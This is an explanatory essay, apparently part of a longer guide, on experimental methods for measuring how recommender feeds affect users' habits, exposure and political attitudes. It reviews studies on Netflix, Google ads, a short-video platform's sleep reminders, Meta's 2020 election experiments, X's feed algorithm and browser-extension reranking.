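Exploration could in principle do more. Suppose that Netflix shows a documentary to a random half of a group of users, and that 3% of them watch it, compared with 1% of the other half. The following week, both halves choose from a fixed menu without that title, and another documentary is picked by 5.1% of the first half and 5.0% of the second. Dividing the later gap of 0.1 percentage points by the earlier gap of 2 gives an effect of 5 percentage points on people who watched only because of the recommendation. This assumes that the recommendation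 had no later effect on people who ignored it. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.1 points would take about 750,000 users in each half, so only platforms could run this experiment.

### Paying people to break a habit

Researchers can also change consumption directly, without estimating anyone's taste. In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on other apps. A randomly chosen quarter could earn about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks in 2020. Participants had been spending 153 minutes a day on these apps.

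During the three weeks of payments, the paid group used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks, without payments, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Because the researchers assigned the payments at random, the differences can't be spurious state dependence. Only about 6% of participants dropped out after learning their group, at similar rates across groups.

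To extrapolate from these numbers, Allcott and colleagues used a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit s, which evolves as

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ),

where x is use in a three-week period and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over. Each unit of the stock raises current use by λ. Write τ₃ for the effect of the payments while they lasted, and τ₄ and τ₅ for the effects in the two periods that followed. The model implies that τ₄ = λρτ₃ and τ₅ = λ(ρτ₄ + ρ²τ₃), and solving these gives

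ρ = τ₅/τ₄ − τ₄/τ₃ ≈ 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.29.

The unrounded figures give 0.299, and 1.15 for λ. By these estimates, a person who spends an extra minute a day on the apps for three weeks will spend an extra 0.34 minutes a day on them over the next three weeks. The effects accumulate in the long run, and the model predicts that average use would fall by about 75 minutes a day if habits didn't form.

The long-run figure is much less certain than the 19 and 12 minutes. The model has two parameters and fits two follow-up effects, so these data can't test whether habits fade in the way it assumes. In the same experiment, a separate, randomly assigned group got a tool for limiting their own screen time, which cut use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. The model implies that this effect should have grown as their habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Participants were also volunteers, and the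 study took place early in the pandemic.

In the best-known result, Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of social media and web browser use to self-control problems, which habit makes worse. They estimated how much people would use the apps if they kept to the amount they had planned. A 2026 Brookings brief by the same researchers repeats the estimate, which doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from recommenders.

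The experiment measured minutes of use, not what people watched, so it shows that using the apps leads to more use but not that tastes for any kind of content changed. Allcott and colleagues leave open why the effect persisted. People may have learned that they could do without the apps and then gradually forgotten, or lost touch with friends there, or stopped reaching for the phone automatically. The recommenders may also have contributed, because they had less data on the paid group for three weeks and might have served those users a worse feed afterwards, which would also have kept them away. Randomising the payments doesn't rule this out.

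## Randomise what users see from inside the platform

A platform controls the feed, so it can randomly change what as many users as it likes see, creating differences in exposure that have nothing to do with their tastes. It usually does this with an A/B test, which assigns some users at random to a changed recommender, leaves the others on the current one and compares their behaviour over a few days or weeks. Netflix's experiment with extra recommendations from one category was a large test of this kind. If Ines's app tests giving extra weight to videos that people finish, and the group with the change watches 3% more, the company will probably launch the change for everyone.

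The 3% isn't evidence of a change in taste, because the two groups were watching different feeds. It also may not predict the effect a year from now. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, a paper from Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn that the effect during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect once users have changed their behaviour in response. To learn about slower changes, a platform can keep the groups on different feeds for much longer, or end the treatment and measure any difference that remains.

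### Keep some users out for years

Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day (Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*), and they keep a holdback group of users who get none of the changes. Comparing other users with this group measures the combined effect of the changes. If an app launches twenty changes in a year that each raised viewing by 0.5% in testing, viewing should be about 10% higher than in the holdback group. If it's only 6% higher, some of the gains faded or overlapped.

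A holdback can last far longer than any outside study. Facebook, for example, has kept 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013. But held-back users and other users still see different feeds throughout, and people who dislike their feed may leave. After several years, the two groups may therefore differ in who remains as well as in what they have seen.

Twitter kept a random group of users on a reverse-chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues measured how much further politicians' tweets travelled among users with the personalised feed than in this group. According to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, they found that personalised ranking amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones.

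*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* uses an equivalent measure from the reader's side. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 tweets and 100 of them, or 10%, appear on her screen. If the Republican politicians among those accounts published 50 of the tweets, 5 of theirs would appear at that rate. If 8 appear, their amplification is 8/5 − 1, or 60%.

This is evidence only about exposure. The ranking may favour those politicians because the user clicked on them before, because other people did, or because their tweets provoke replies. None of this shows whether she likes them more than she would have under the other feed. Twitter could have used the holdback to test that by offering both groups the same tweets, since it had already given comparable people different feeds for a long time.

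### End the treatment and compare again

In a post-period design, all groups return to the same system, and researchers treat any remaining gap between them as carried over from the treatment. Hohnhold and colleagues developed methods for measuring this kind of learned change on Google's search page, where people can become "blind" to ads (less inclined to click on them) or "sighted" (more inclined).

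In an invented example, a search engine shows a random group of users more ads for three months. In the first days, before users' habits change, revenue per search in that group is 8% higher. At the end, everyone gets the normal number of ads again, and the treated group clicks on 9 ads for every 10 that the control group clicks on, because the extra ads have taught them to ignore ads. Long-run revenue would be 1.08 × 0.90 ≈ 0.97 of its old level, so the change that looked profitable at first would lose about 3%.

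Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's blindness to ads depends on the quality of the ads they saw or clicked on earlier, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. According to the blogger glinden's *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), this work led Google to halve advertising on mobile devices.

Users keep learning in the post-period. People who see normal ads again may start to click again, so an average over several weeks understates what they had learned. A platform can avoid this by comparing two groups while the treatment is still running. One group has had the extra ads for months, and the other is a new set of users each day who get the extra ads for that day only. Both groups see the same number of ads on any given day, so a gap in their clicks comes from the first group's longer experience.

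Search ads suit the post-period design well, to the extent that the ads depend on the query. Two people who type "running shoes" after the treatment ends see much the same page, which is close to a fixed menu. But the gap in their behaviour may reflect information more than taste, because users may have learned that the ads are poor. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a summary by the same researchers for a Google data-science blog, suggests that much of the method would work for other questions, such as how often people visit a site. On a personalised feed, though, users still see different menus after returning to the same system, because the recommender keeps a record of what each person did.

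### The sleep reminders

Luo and colleagues studied a sleep-reminder campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform assigned 10% of its users to the treatment. When a treated user opened the app late at night, the ranker added a constant to the scores of celebrities' sleep-reminder clips until one appeared in their feed, then removed the bonus. Each treated user therefore got at most one boosted clip, while the platform serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

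Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 controls. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The rises of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in overall use are intention-to-treat effects, meaning they are differences between the full groups as assigned, including the many treated users who never saw a reminder. For people who saw one only because of the boost, the researchers estimate rises of about 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in overall use. These estimates depend on the assumption that the boost affected people only by putting a reminder in their feed.

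Overall use was still 0.8 to 1.0% higher in the treated group for six weeks after the campaign, then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Late-night use faded from 13.8% above the control group in the campaign week to 3.6% above in the eighth week after it. (The researchers used weekly data for these figures, so they differ slightly from the daily ones.)

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had found a latent taste for celebrity content. The small dose supports this, because one clip of an actor telling people to go to bed is unlikely to give viewers a lasting taste for anything. The mix of recommended videos also changed, and the categories that had appeared most in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign generally gained the most. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treated group than in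 the control group (about 4.1% of the feed instead of 3.9%), anime was 2.5% higher and sport 1.3% higher. Watching of live streams, which the campaign didn't touch, stayed the same, so people hadn't simply become more attached to the app.

Other results fit less well. Treated users became more likely to watch what the app showed them in almost every category. For games, the number of videos recommended rose by 6.8% over the eight weeks and the number played by 8.8%, so the chance of playing a recommended video rose by roughly 2%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, as in Omar's case (c), but a change in the users, as in case (b), would produce the same figures.

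The celebrity category gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, less than games, anime or sport, which is odd if the recommender had just learned that users like celebrities. The researchers also expected the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The campaign-week estimates were highest for these users, at 1.1% and 1.7%, compared with about zero for users who had seen the most and 0.6% for those who had seen the least. But none of the differences between these groups is statistically significant, so this part of the argument is weak.

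Habit is a rival explanation. After a week of staying up later, some people may keep doing so, and the slow fading of late-night use resembles the fading that Allcott and colleagues found when their payments ended. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and wouldn't change the mix across 38 categories. But if games and anime, for example, are more popular at 2 a.m. than at 2 p.m., extra hours at night would raise their share even if the recommender learned nothing. Comparing the mix hour by hour would test whether this explains the change.

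The platform could have separated the explanations better by showing both groups the same unseen clips, in shuffled order, a week after the campaign. The clips would have included games, sport, celebrities and the subjects that had declined, such as books and cars. Similar choices in both groups would suggest that the recommender's memory caused the difference in use. If the treated group had chosen more celebrity and games clips, that would mean the users themselves had changed.

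The platform had enough users for such a test. If seeing a reminder raised the share of celebrity and games clips in a person's picks by 2 percentage points, the groups would differ by about 0.32 points, because assignment to the treatment raised the chance of seeing one by only 16 points. With an SD of 20 points, that difference is 0.016 SD, and detecting it would require about 61,000 users per group.

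The platform could also have deleted the campaign week from the recommender's records for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use in that half had fallen back to the control group's level while the other half kept watching, the recommender's record of that week would explain the persistence. If both halves had kept watching, the cause would be a change in the users themselves, or what the shared models had learned from all of them.

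### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known experiments from inside a platform measured attitudes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting American users around the 2020 presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested demoting content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Two later papers came from the same project. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) tested cutting posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and *The Effects of Political Advertising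 on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) tested removing political ads.

| Study | Users | Length | Change in what users saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook, and a separate Instagram sample | 3 months | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
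| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | No measurable change on eight outcomes |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Nearly 16,000 | 3 months | Untrustworthy sources fell by about 70% | No measurable change |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Political ads removed | No detectable change in knowledge or polarization |

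Users of the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), their share of like-minded content on Facebook fell from 53.7% to 48.1% and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, while they saw more from moderate sources. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, the like-minded share fell much further, but the share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9% and the share from sources on neither side rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. On a typical day, a control user saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, and a treated user saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

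These null results are informative because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of their eight main outcomes. On a thermometer gap with an SD of 35 points, as in Stray and colleagues' sample, 0.12 SD is about 4 points, or seven years of the national trend. For affective polarization, the study could detect an effect as small as 0.019 SD, or about 0.7 points. Everyone answered the same questions, so the survey serves as a fixed menu for attitudes, and a difference in answers could not have come directly from a difference in feeds.

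The researchers took their measurements while the feeds still differed, so the results can't show whether an effect would appear later. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that the experiment couldn't undo years of earlier Facebook use. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, and adding more might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them.

The surveys barely measured tastes for content. The nearest outcome is how much people reported using like-minded media outside Facebook, which changed by less than 0.07 SD. Treated users became more likely to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw (by 0.13 SD), and Nyhan and colleagues read this as users seeking out congenial material despite the algorithm. The demotion itself may also have caused the increase. If it removed the like-minded posts with middling scores, the ones that remained were those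 the ranker had scored as most likely to draw engagement, and users would have commented on those more often even if their tastes had not changed.

### When the control group's feed changes

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory content. In a letter in *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, although the changes altered the ranked feed that served as the control.

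The letter's evidence comes from a separate set of Meta data on views of news links. The share of these views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap would have been about 22% without them. If the measures worked only from election day, for 51 of the 91 days, the gap would have been about 32%. Both estimates are rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently. In either case, the ordinary ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by a smaller margin.

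Bagchi and colleagues list reasons for caution about their estimate, including a possible surge in election misinformation that could have made the drop look larger. It is also unclear when each measure was in force. A leaked congressional memo covers 12 of the 63 measures. Jackson, who helped write the memo, reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) that Meta withdrew several of these measures by early December and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The experiment ended on 23 December, so the withdrawn measures were in force for only part of it.

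According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science* still published an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

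Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the baseline was an unusual version of Facebook. The ranked feed was calmer than usual, so switching to a chronological feed could remove less harm, and the study may have missed an effect that Facebook's ordinary ranking would have had. The letter measures exposure, not attitudes, so it provides no evidence of such an effect. Nyhan and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, since both of their groups had the ranked feed and presumably got the emergency measures. Their result still describes like-minded content during a period when Meta was trying to calm the platform.

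The study of untrustworthy sources has the same weakness, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. He adds that the treatment removed only about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It also covered only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice, so any source they missed counted as trustworthy.

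### Interference between users

An experiment gives a clean estimate only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. On a platform it often does, and researchers call this interference. Suppose an app tests a ranking that favours angry posts on 10% of its users. Omar, who is in the control group, has 200 friends, and about 20 of them get the new feed. They reshare more angry posts, some of which reach him, so he is partly treated. If the app launched the ranking for everyone, all 200 friends would have it, and people who post might start writing angrier posts because those did well. The test measures only the effect of changing one person's feed while most other people's feeds stay the same.

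This also limits the Meta results. Iyer notes that people with the chronological feed saw posts that friends had shared after reading algorithmic feeds. If ranking polarizes a country mainly by changing what people write, both groups would read the same angrier posts and the comparison would show no difference.

The sleep campaign's treatment and control groups also shared a model. If treated users' responses changed how that model represents celebrity videos, the control group's feed would have changed as well. A clip that treated users watched a lot could also have risen in everyone's ranking. Luo and colleagues argue that such spillovers were small, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each user's feed depends largely on her own history. They expect any spillover to have made the two groups more alike, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds. That direction is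 more likely, but if the shared model had started showing celebrity clips to control users who didn't want them, those users might have watched less, and the gap between the groups would overstate the effect.

A platform can reduce interference by training a separate model for each group on that group's data alone, though each model then learns from fewer users. This doesn't stop posts from travelling between friends. For that, the platform can randomise whole communities, so that most of a person's friends get the same feed as she does, but the number of users required rises steeply, by a factor of

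1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in a community and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between communities. With communities of 1,000 people and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take some 69,000 users per group, where 6,300 would do if the platform assigned people one by one.

### What the company controls

Under the partnership's terms, Meta couldn't block the publication of any result and didn't pay the academics, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to observe its work, judged the studies rigorous. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and found that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

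Researchers depend on the platform for measurements as well as permission. Facebook's own classifier decided which sources were like-minded, and outsiders can't rerun it. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, argues that relying on such classifiers makes the findings harder to replicate, and that peer reviewers can't properly assess work that doesn't disclose that it relies on them. The platform in the sleep study likewise kept the size of its ranking bonus secret, so nobody else can reproduce the treatment.

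Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their study plans. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows it is being studied could alter its feed to improve its image. They don't claim that Meta did this in 2020, when the US election gave it another reason to change its feed. A public, dated log of major ranking changes would let readers check whether a control group's feed had changed during a study.

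Companies also decide whether an experiment can be repeated. Meta stopped third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the UTS article quotes Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues as saying the treatment they tested "is no longer possible" there. Jackson reports that no similar partnership studied the 2024 election. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, New York University's social media research centre, notes that platforms seldom agree to such experiments. Some researchers have therefore started changing people's feeds without asking the platform.

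## Randomise real feeds without the platform's help

Researchers can pay users to change their own feed settings. In 2023, for example, X let every user choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological one, so researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one or the other and test the algorithm that the platform really runs. To test rankers that no platform offers, researchers can give volunteers a browser extension, a small program that alters the platform's web pages before the volunteers see them.

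### Paying people to switch feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who were on X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, which asked which feed they normally used and randomly assigned them to either the algorithmic "For you" tab or the chronological "Following" tab. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned tab and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 of them completed about seven weeks later.

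At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. Among people who began with the chronological feed, comparing those told to switch with those told to stay gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who began with the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off.

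To see how the feeds differed, the researchers paid some participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each tab, and a language model labelled the posts. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed than in the same user's chronological feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11% in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed.

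The second survey gave these averages for the four groups.

| | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Algorithm to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among top policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
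| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of all questions about policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off moved the same index by 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed an index of partisanship and affective polarization.

The null result for turning the algorithm off is fairly precise, because 3,759 people took part in that comparison. The interval implied by the published p-value runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so a leftward shift of 0.12 SD is very unlikely. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the asymmetry is also unlikely to be due to chance.

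The estimate for turning the algorithm on is weaker because it rests on only 1,206 people, in groups of 626 and 580. Its standard error is about 0.043 SD, so only an estimate above roughly 0.084 SD could have been significant. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, every significant estimate would overstate it. Gauthier and colleagues chose the sample size to fit their budget, without a formal calculation. The p-value for the overall index (0.004) is more reassuring than those for its three parts (0.007 to 0.026). The shift came from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample is too small to test that difference reliably.

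### Why turning it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think follow lists explain part of the asymmetry. After the second survey, they collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants. People who had switched to the algorithm followed a more conservative mix of accounts (by 0.17 SD) than people who had stayed on the chronological feed, and more conservative activists in particular (0.18 SD). The shares of liberal accounts and news outlets didn't change significantly. The follow lists of people who switched the algorithm off didn't change significantly either, so they kept seeing posts from accounts they had found while it was on.

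They checked what this does to a feed by looking at the chronological tab, where ranking plays no part. Among people who began on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that tab was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who hadn't (interval 2.6 to 15.5). The groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment. This gap is about three times the difference between the two tabs for a given user, which suggests that the algorithm's largest effect on what people saw may have come through whom they followed. The evidence is thin, though, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them began on the chronological feed, the estimate depends on about 150 people.

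If the follow list is the cause, users will keep seeing similar content after the algorithm is turned off, whether or not their preferences have changed. This would also explain why Guess and colleagues saw no change in attitudes when they moved Facebook users to a chronological feed, because the participants kept friends, pages and groups that Facebook's ranking may have helped them find.

The groups also saw different accounts they could follow, since activists wrote more of the posts in the algorithmic feed. Someone who follows a conservative activist may always have liked such commentary but never come across that account, or may have acquired the taste over the seven weeks. Researchers could test whether the groups' tastes differed by showing them all the same twenty unfamiliar accounts and asking which they would follow.

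Changes to the follow list can't fully explain the result either, because people who switched to the algorithm answered the same opinion questions differently from those who stayed on the chronological feed. Something about them had changed, even if it was only which issues came to mind first. The experiment doesn't show whether the change would last without the new accounts, because nobody turned the algorithm on and then back off. A follow-up could return the switchers to the chronological feed, unfollow the newly added accounts for a random half of them, and survey everyone again after another seven weeks. If opinions went back only in the half with restored lists, the accounts were sustaining the change. If neither half went back, the change no longer depended on the feed.

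People's views may also have settled before the study began. In the table, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm reached about the same levels after seven weeks as people who had used the algorithm all along. This could happen if long-term users had already responded to the algorithm and seven weeks without it were too few to reverse years of exposure. But nobody assigned the original feeds at random, so long-term users may have held those views anyway.

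The asymmetry could instead come from the kind of people who choose a chronological feed. They were slightly older and whiter than the others, more often had a college degree (63% against 56%) and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used people's characteristics to predict which feed each person would start on, and this prediction didn't explain who responded. They concede that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control. Someone who had deliberately avoided the algorithm might react more strongly to it than someone who had never thought about the setting.

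A cleaner test would randomly assign people to feeds on the day they join, before they have a follow list or habits on the platform. Outside researchers could pay people without accounts to open one, although these people might not resemble ordinary new users.

Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook. One in 2018 reduced political polarization, and one during the 2020 election reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, though that effect missed the preregistered threshold for significance. Leaving removes posts from followed accounts, which a chronological feed keeps. But it also removes friends' news, notifications and adverts, so these experiments are consistent with the follow-list explanation but don't rule out others.

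### Intercepting the feed

A browser extension gives researchers control over individual posts. The versions that Stray and colleagues and Piccardi's group built work in roughly this way:

1. The page asks the platform for posts, and the platform sends a batch (35 at a time on X, including adverts). The extension catches the reply before the page displays it.
2. The extension sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server.
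3. The server scores the posts. Scoring every post with a large language model would be slow, so a small classifier can first pick out the political ones for the larger model to score.
4. The server reorders, removes or adds posts according to the user's group and sends the batch back, and the page displays it as usual.
5. As the user scrolls, the extension records which posts appear on the screen, along with likes, reposts and clicks.

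The control group's posts go through the same steps but return in their original order. The last step records the posts shown to people, including those they ignored, which browsing panels and most donated data leave out. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items and 84 million engagement actions this way.

Scoring takes time, and a slower feed may drive users away. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the server took half a second and fetching the posts took longer, so the total delay was usually one to two seconds. They introduced the delay gradually over each user's first two weeks to avoid a sudden slowdown. They also had to decide how many posts to fetch at once, because the server can only reorder posts it has received. Facebook sends posts five at a time, so they displayed ten and fetched another 35 in the background.

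Moving posts down is easier than moving them up. The extension can hold a post back and show it if the user scrolls far enough, which makes it less prominent without censoring it. To move posts up, the researchers need posts to promote, but the platform has already chosen the ones it sends. If it chose them for predicted engagement, even the least engaging post in the batch may be quite engaging, so reordering the batch can't show what would happen under a recommender with a different aim. The guide by Piccardi and colleagues describes three ways to get other posts: writing them, collecting them from a list of public accounts, or copying them from other participants' feeds. Invented posts need working like and reply buttons, or users will notice. Copying posts risks showing strangers something the author meant only for friends.

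A browser extension also can't change feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media. Because it changes individual feeds, it misses any effects that spread between users.

It also doesn't isolate the user from the platform's recommender. If the extension hides angry posts and so she stops liking them, the platform may send her fewer. Part of the effect would then come from the platform's updated estimate of her, as with the sleep reminders. Researchers can measure this by comparing the batches the platform sends to each group before the extension changes them.

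Technical faults also disrupt long experiments. For about two weeks, one of the rankers in Stray and colleagues' study worked at x.com but not at twitter.com. In January, a program that labelled new posts failed for 16 days, so another ranker kept serving old posts. Such faults weaken the treatment and probably make its effect look smaller.

### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested one type of content, hostile political posts, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025). They used GPT-3.5, a language model, to check each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence, and refusal to accept facts that favour the other side. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

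The participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They took part for ten days in July and August 2024, with no intervention for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party. Each experiment had its own control group.

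The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder than theirs did (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Each interval only just excludes zero, but these are separate groups of people, and their ratings moved in opposite directions, as predicted. If both results estimate a single symmetric effect, their weighted average is about 2.3 points, roughly three standard errors from zero, which is much better evidence than either result alone.

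The difference in dose makes a single effect less plausible. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first intervention cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or around 15 posts a day, while the second raised it by 23%, or around 4. A change nearly four times as large would normally have a bigger effect. Each inserted post may have had more effect, because the extension drew them from the 100 highest-scoring candidates. Alternatively, the true effects may differ in size, since the intervals are wide enough to allow this.

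Questions inside the feed gave somewhat larger estimates for the group with fewer hostile posts (3.24 points) and about the same for the group with more (−2.56). While reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, people also reported less anger (down 5.05 points on a 100-point scale) and less sadness (down 3.68), and they reported more of both when hostile posts were added. These emotional differences had disappeared by the final survey. Participants weren't asked about the other party again after that survey, so the study can't show whether the warmth lasted longer than the anger.

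### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same approach for longer and on more platforms. Stray and colleagues ran a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce polarization, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their extension used these to rank Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for 6,657 people, while 2,729 controls kept the platforms' own ranking.

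| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization index (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing curiosity, compassion or reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 |
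| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Only the rankers with effects of −0.042 and −0.044 are individually significant at the 5% level. The standard errors are all about 0.018, and the best and worst rankers differ by about 1.6 standard errors, so the table doesn't show which approach works best. The pooled effect of 0.027 SD is the better summary. Add News, which was meant to inform people, didn't improve their scores on questions about recent news.

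Treated users spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, where control users spent about three minutes. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and posts that contradict people's expectations may be unpleasant to read. Showing people more of something they didn't ask for can therefore reduce hostility while making the feed feel worse.

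The study collected data for six months, but participants had been treated for less time than that when they answered the surveys. The two bridging rankers started on 6 September 2024. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. The final survey ran from 10 to 20 January, so nobody had been treated for more than about four and a half months. The pooled estimate also includes a survey from the week before the November election, when three rankers had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured long-run effects, since users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That is plausible for the January answers but not for all the earlier ones.

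### Who followed the instructions, and who stayed

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 6,043 completed first survey | 1,662 | 17,095 installed extension |
| Analysed | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Length of treatment | 7 weeks | 7 days | Up to about 19 weeks before final survey |
| Kept participants on the assigned feed | Payment and reminders | Extension, on desktop only | Extension, on desktop only |
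| Evidence of lasting effects after treatment | None collected | None collected | None collected |

People who choose the setting themselves can change it back. In Gauthier and colleagues' second survey, 85% of participants said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this only for those who ran the extension, and 89% of them were on the right tab. If the other 15% in each group had used the opposite feed, the share of people on the algorithmic feed would have differed between the groups by about 71 percentage points, not 100. The effect of switching would then be nearer 0.18 SD than 0.12. The researchers report that their estimates for people who complied were very similar to those for everyone.

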